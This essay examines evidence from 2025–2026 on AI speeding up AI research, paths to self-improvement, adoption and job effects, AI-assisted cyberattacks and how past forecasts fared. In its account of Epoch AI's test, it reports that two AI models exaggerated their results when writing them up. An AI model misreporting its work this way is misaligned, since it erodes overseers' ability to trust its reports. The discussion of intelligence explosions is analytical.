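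Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made roughly two years' progress in one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. It also found that AI working without people cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

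The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and the newest models score so highly on many of these tasks that their results hardly differ. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

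METR's figures also leave the bottleneck question open. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. A speed-up of 1.7 shows only that waiting that cannot be shortened makes up less than about 59 per cent of the work, since 1 divided by 0.59 is 1.7. The maximum speed could be just above the present speed or a hundred times higher.

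Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes details of the bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which are needed to calculate r. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that readers cannot check the analysis behind that conclusion. They have to trust METR, which took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

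Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as it was before AI helped much with the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. In early November, Anthropic said in documents for its share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord's argument applies directly to whether it will compound, because a year of faster progress would look the same at the start of an explosion as in a single doubling of speed.

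### What AI researchers' assistants can and cannot do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work that the company's researchers hand over to AI agents. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both about 20 per cent of the time.

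These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers probably hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the rise from 23 to 46 per cent understates their progress. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so the speed-up depends on money and chips.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to change AI research soon, as it has changed mathematics. Patel accepts that current systems rarely ask deep new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI than in mathematics. Mathematicians settle conjectures as a means to understanding, whereas AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models better and don't need to know why it works. On this view, most progress in AI has come from persistence and from combining known ideas. Patel reports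 one researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

This is a strong argument, but checking an idea takes far more time and computing power in AI than in mathematics. A computer can check a short proof in minutes, while testing a new training method may take weeks on expensive chips, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, has tested something close to Patel's claim. It asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had a clear goal, a measurable result and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15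 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both exaggerated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already knew about the human method.

The comparison was biased against the AI systems because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and nobody counted the human teams that tried something similar and failed. It also tested only one method, which is a small sample. Still, Patel expects AI to excel at well-defined, practical problems of this kind, and it did not excel at this one in October.

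Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less defined research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. Agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' authors judged the work. The agents managed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The agents kept going when an approach had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback. Salvaggio quotes the conclusion that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses". Hill-climbing means making small changes one at a time and keeping those that raise a score.

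Two questions are too few to establish a general rule, and authors may judge answers harshly when they differ from their own. But the result fits OpenAI's uneven figures and METR's finding about the most important parts of training. In 2026, AI has made people's research much faster, but it cannot replace the people who decide what to try.

### Three ways for AI to improve itself

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to improve AI, which are design, cultural and cooperative self-improvement. In design self-improvement, the kind Good described, an AI builds a better AI. In cultural self-improvement, systems pass knowledge on to later systems. For example, models can select or write the training data for their successors, which Genewein and colleagues think is probably happening already. In cooperative self-improvement, groups of systems get better at dividing up work and checking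 one another.

The tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis mainly concern design improvement. Cycles of cultural and cooperative improvement can be much faster, because an agent can share a useful trick without anyone training a new model, but the gains may also run out sooner. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting the software around its model to make some gains and then stop improving, unless the model also improves. People who hold the embedded view should find cultural and cooperative improvement the most natural kinds, so their view does not rule out self-improvement, but only makes it less likely to happen in a lone machine.

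Several limits could slow all three. Some come from physics, some from society, and some only from the present state of the technology.

| Limit | Kind | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of signals and the energy that computing needs | Physical | Better chips, up to a point |
| The time it takes to build chip factories and power stations | Physical and social | Robots, money and quicker permits |
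| Money for larger training runs | Social | Profits or investors' confidence |
| Laws, safety checks and company policy | Social | A decision by people |
| The length of a training run | Mostly technical | More efficient methods |
| A shortage of human text | Technical | Practice in simulations and the real world |
| Work that no program can grade | Technical and social | Better automatic judges, or more human ones |
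| Poor choice of what to research | Technical | Unknown |

AI research can remove technical limits, so they delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. The abstraction barrier, if it exists, would be an exception. Physical limits are fixed, but they seem a long way off. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and so may the best possible neural network.

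The social limits matter most in the next few years, and growth figures in Genewein and colleagues give a rough idea of their size. Each year, better chips multiply the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5, companies multiply their spending by 2.5, and better algorithms multiply what each unit of computing can do by about 3. Together these raise effective computing power about elevenfold a year. If spending stopped growing, the yearly increase would fall to 4.5-fold. If spending kept growing and AI doubled the pace of progress only in algorithms, the increase would rise to about 34-fold, because the yearly gain from algorithms would go from threefold to ninefold.

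*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses similar trends to argue that AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Much of AI's growth comes from buying more chips, so it would slow if investors lost confidence, however good the algorithms became. The dependence claim is therefore true of AI research as companies now do it. But the figure of 4.5 means that a spending freeze would greatly slow progress without stopping it.

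Outsiders could learn more if companies published their generation times, as Ord suggests, especially for the two main stages of training. If those times kept falling as AI took over more of the research, the waiting that cannot be shortened must be small. If they stayed the same for several generations while AI did more of the work, the bottleneck would be close.

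## How fast capability changes society, and whose forecasts have held

Most people notice advances in AI only when somebody puts the models to use, however quickly companies improve them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades because organisations adapt slowly, while the AI Futures Project expects capable systems to remove many of the obstacles themselves. By late 2026 AI had more than a billion users but had made little visible difference to economic output.

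### Users, hours and output

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). According to Tech.eu, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). A monthly count is easier to raise than a weekly one because it includes people who opened the app only once that month, and many people use both products. Still, electric motors took decades to reach factories that would have benefited from them.

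In a quarterly survey of American adults that Dror Poleg tracks, nearly four in ten employed respondents said in the second quarter of 2026 that they had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from about three in ten in late 2024.

Surveys of firms differ much more. The US Census Bureau finds that about 20 per cent of firms use AI, while a survey of executives suggests that over 80 per cent of employees do. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, explains that much of the difference comes from the size of firms. If one firm with 910 workers uses AI and nine firms with 10 workers each do not, then 10 per cent of the firms use it, but that one firm employs 91 per cent of the workers.

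Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in 80 per cent of occupations at least one worker in five used generative AI, but usually fewer than half did. A job's exposure to AI explained only about half of the variation in use between workers. AI use could therefore grow a lot without better models if other workers caught up with their keener colleagues.

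The time people save is the best link between AI use and output. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that AI saved 2.2 per cent of all American working hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 per cent a year earlier. That is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. If workers had spent all the saved time on equally productive work, the rise over that year would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth.

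The real contribution could be smaller, since people may spend the saved time on breaks or misjudge how much they saved. In early 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. The estimate based on self-reports could also understate AI's value, because it leaves out work that people do better with AI or would not otherwise have attempted.

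Experiments on particular tasks often find bigger gains. SIEPR describes a large call centre where an AI assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15 per cent overall and by 30 per cent among novices. But when researchers gave an assistant to Kenyan entrepreneurs, the less skilled ones earned less than similar entrepreneurs without one, because they followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses.

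None of this has shown up clearly in national statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly covers evidence up to June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small. American productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The easiest effects to see come from building AI. Investment in data centres has soared, and demand for memory chips and other parts has pushed up prices enough to raise inflation.

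Sales have also grown very fast. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May. That revenue is strong evidence that customers find its models useful, but it equals only about 0.15 per cent of American output.

### Call centres and young workers

Customer support is a natural place to look for jobs lost to AI, because chatbots can already do much of the work. Sam Altman has said that customer support will be "totally gone". In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasts this forecast with outsourcing's continued growth in the Philippines.

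The workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009. Those were the eight most recent, and the latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs had grown in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, only the other office work has kept growing. Of the workers who moved to new jobs, about 11 per cent went into better-paid fields such as technical support or software, and half went into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

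The Philippine industry association reports the opposite trend. The country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but it would still have to grow by about 4 per cent a year to reach 2.14 million.

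Both sets of figures could be right. Revelio Labs says the decline began in rich countries, and firms there may be moving the remaining work to cheaper places. AI could help them do so. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The Philippine total also includes back-office work and ends in 2025. As The Straits Times points out, AI could have displaced some workers even though the total grew, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

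The best recent study of the whole American economy is the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who used payroll records for millions of workers up to June. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

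Some of the gap probably has other causes. It shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and it is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and SIEPR cites two papers that date the fall in hiring to the months in between. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that the gap remains after they allow for interest rates, but they call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

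Other studies have conflicting results. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because people take longer to find new jobs. SIEPR, using a different measure of exposure, finds that unemployment rose by 0.77 points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 among the least exposed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. The effect on total employment must still be small if the answer depends this much on how economists measure exposure, though it could be serious for people starting their careers.

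### Attacks that needed nobody's consent

Computer crime changed much faster. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or under 7 a day. Many of the October cases probably involved AI, but the count also includes break-ins that did not.

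Unlike a hospital adopting a new diagnostic tool, a criminal needs nobody's approval to use AI, and the targets are already online. The AI doesn't have to be reliable, because the criminal loses little when an attack fails. An agent that succeeds one time in a hundred would be useless for ordinary work, but a criminal who uses it to attack 300 networks has a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Slow institutions even help the attacker, since a company that takes three months to install a security update stays vulnerable during that time.

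Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that institutions still determine how much harm the attacks do. The National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That reply is fair, but they would have to concede that the delays in their model apply mainly to people who need someone else's agreement. The AI Futures Project's view that the most aggressive users set the pace fits this case better.

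### Forecasts compared

Both sides have made forecasts that can be checked against later events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters predicted events related to global risks. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The source for Dario Amodei's forecast about jobs is the earlier version of the payroll study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). The sceptics who made forecasts include the programmer Andrej Karpathy, whom Wiblin quotes, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims that superintelligence is near. Marcus also made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher.

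| Who | When | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2021 | A year-by-year scenario up to 2026 | Mostly right about the technology, mostly wrong about society |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | A 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI did so in July 2025 |
| Marcus | December 2024 | AI will not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
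| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | *AI 2027*'s figures for 2025 | Progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI agents need another decade to work properly | Karpathy reversed this view two months later |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | AI will transform the economy over decades; 2027 will look much like 2025 | Too early to judge |
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | Not yet due; no widespread job losses by June 2026 |
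| Altman | 2025 | Customer support will be "totally gone" | No deadline; call-centre jobs 5.3 per cent below their peak |
| Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock | 2026 | That year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years | No significant rise that summer |

### Forecasts of capability

The tournament's participants badly underestimated AI progress. On the Olympiad and three other tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and subject experts gave them 24.6 per cent. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

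The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So they underestimated software and overestimated technology that needs large industrial plants, which fits the dependence claim. Neither group did better overall than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

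The AI Futures Project compared how fast each quantity in its scenario, *AI 2027*, had changed with how fast it was forecast to change. For example, *AI 2027* forecast that scores on a programming test would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best system scored 74.5, so scores rose about a fifth as much as forecast. Spending on computing mostly kept pace with the forecast, and OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

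The overall figure of 65 per cent depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project first averaged them within categories, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. Another result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the project's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error.

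Events since February have matched the scenario more closely. In the scenario, the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year by 2026, and Anthropic's was already at $47 billion in May. The scenario also has AI speeding up AI research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a speed-up of about 1.7, although it measured something slightly different.

People who expected rapid progress in capability have therefore forecast better since 2021 than most people who doubted it. Williams, a sceptic himself, agrees. Dreyfus and Collins had earlier underestimated how well machines would handle language, and Karpathy's forecast of a decade held for only two months. Marcus may still win the bet, since the tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. But they also include turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and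 Claude has now done this for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Forecasts of social effects

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario appears to have been much more accurate about technology than about society. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about most things, also describe his technical predictions as eerily accurate. They add that his social predictions were wrong even about the direction of change, which he has conceded. He had expected AI propaganda to become so effective that the internet would split into separate political territories.

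Predictions of rapid job losses have also been premature so far. But some changes come faster than forecasters expect, as the growth in AI companies' revenue did. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, participants expected a programming score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the best system reached 81. Yet they expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did.

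The evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, but not yet their forecast that those effects will take decades. Social change can come earlier or later than forecast, and the autumn's cyberattacks came earlier than one would expect from a model based on organisations and regulators.

### Vague forecasts and forgotten ones

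Some forecasts are too vague to score. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October that "the singularity is here". In the same speech, he predicts that science will speed up but does not say by how much or by when (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). Critics who said that deep learning would soon "hit a wall" did not say what would count as hitting one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis does not predict any particular effect.

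The choice of examples can also mislead. People remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it turned out well. If 50 people had each written a scenario with a 5 per cent chance of looking good four years later, the chance that at least one would look good is 92 per cent. The table also starts in 2021. If it started in the 1960s, it would include Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and believers in superintelligence would look much worse.

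How well a forecast scores also depends on when it is graded. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI revenue would reach about $100 billion a year to be well behind schedule, because OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning less than half of that in the spring of 2026. By July, according to Wiblin, the two companies were on course to pass $200 billion by the end of the year.

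We also can't use a good record on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

### What two more years could show

*AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, so its dates will have proved right or wrong by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project later adjusted the scenario for the slower pace of progress in 2025 and for expected limits on computing and staff. The revised version, which puts the same transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030, will be harder to judge.

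The survey of time savings could help distinguish between the two sides' forecasts sooner than most measures. If savings keep rising by about half a point a year, they will reach roughly 3.7 per cent of working hours by the end of 2028, and economists will struggle to distinguish the effect from ordinary changes in productivity. If they reach 10 per cent by then, and people use the time productively, the gain would add about three points a year to growth. That would be obvious, because American productivity has grown by only about 2 per cent a year since the 1940s.

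More data could also help explain the gap in young people's employment. If high interest rates caused it, it should close after borrowing becomes cheaper, but if AI caused it, it should keep widening as models improve and eventually appear among experienced workers too. For call centres, researchers would need to know how many enquiries each company handles as well as how many people it employs. A company that answers more enquiries with fewer staff has probably automated some of the work, whereas one with fewer enquiries and fewer staff may just have lost customers.

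Two years should be enough to show how quickly organisations can respond to a threat. If AI-assisted break-ins fall back within a year because companies have installed overdue security updates, institutions can adapt faster than the history of electric motors suggests. Forecasts of change over decades will take longer to test, and Amodei's deadline is not until 2030.
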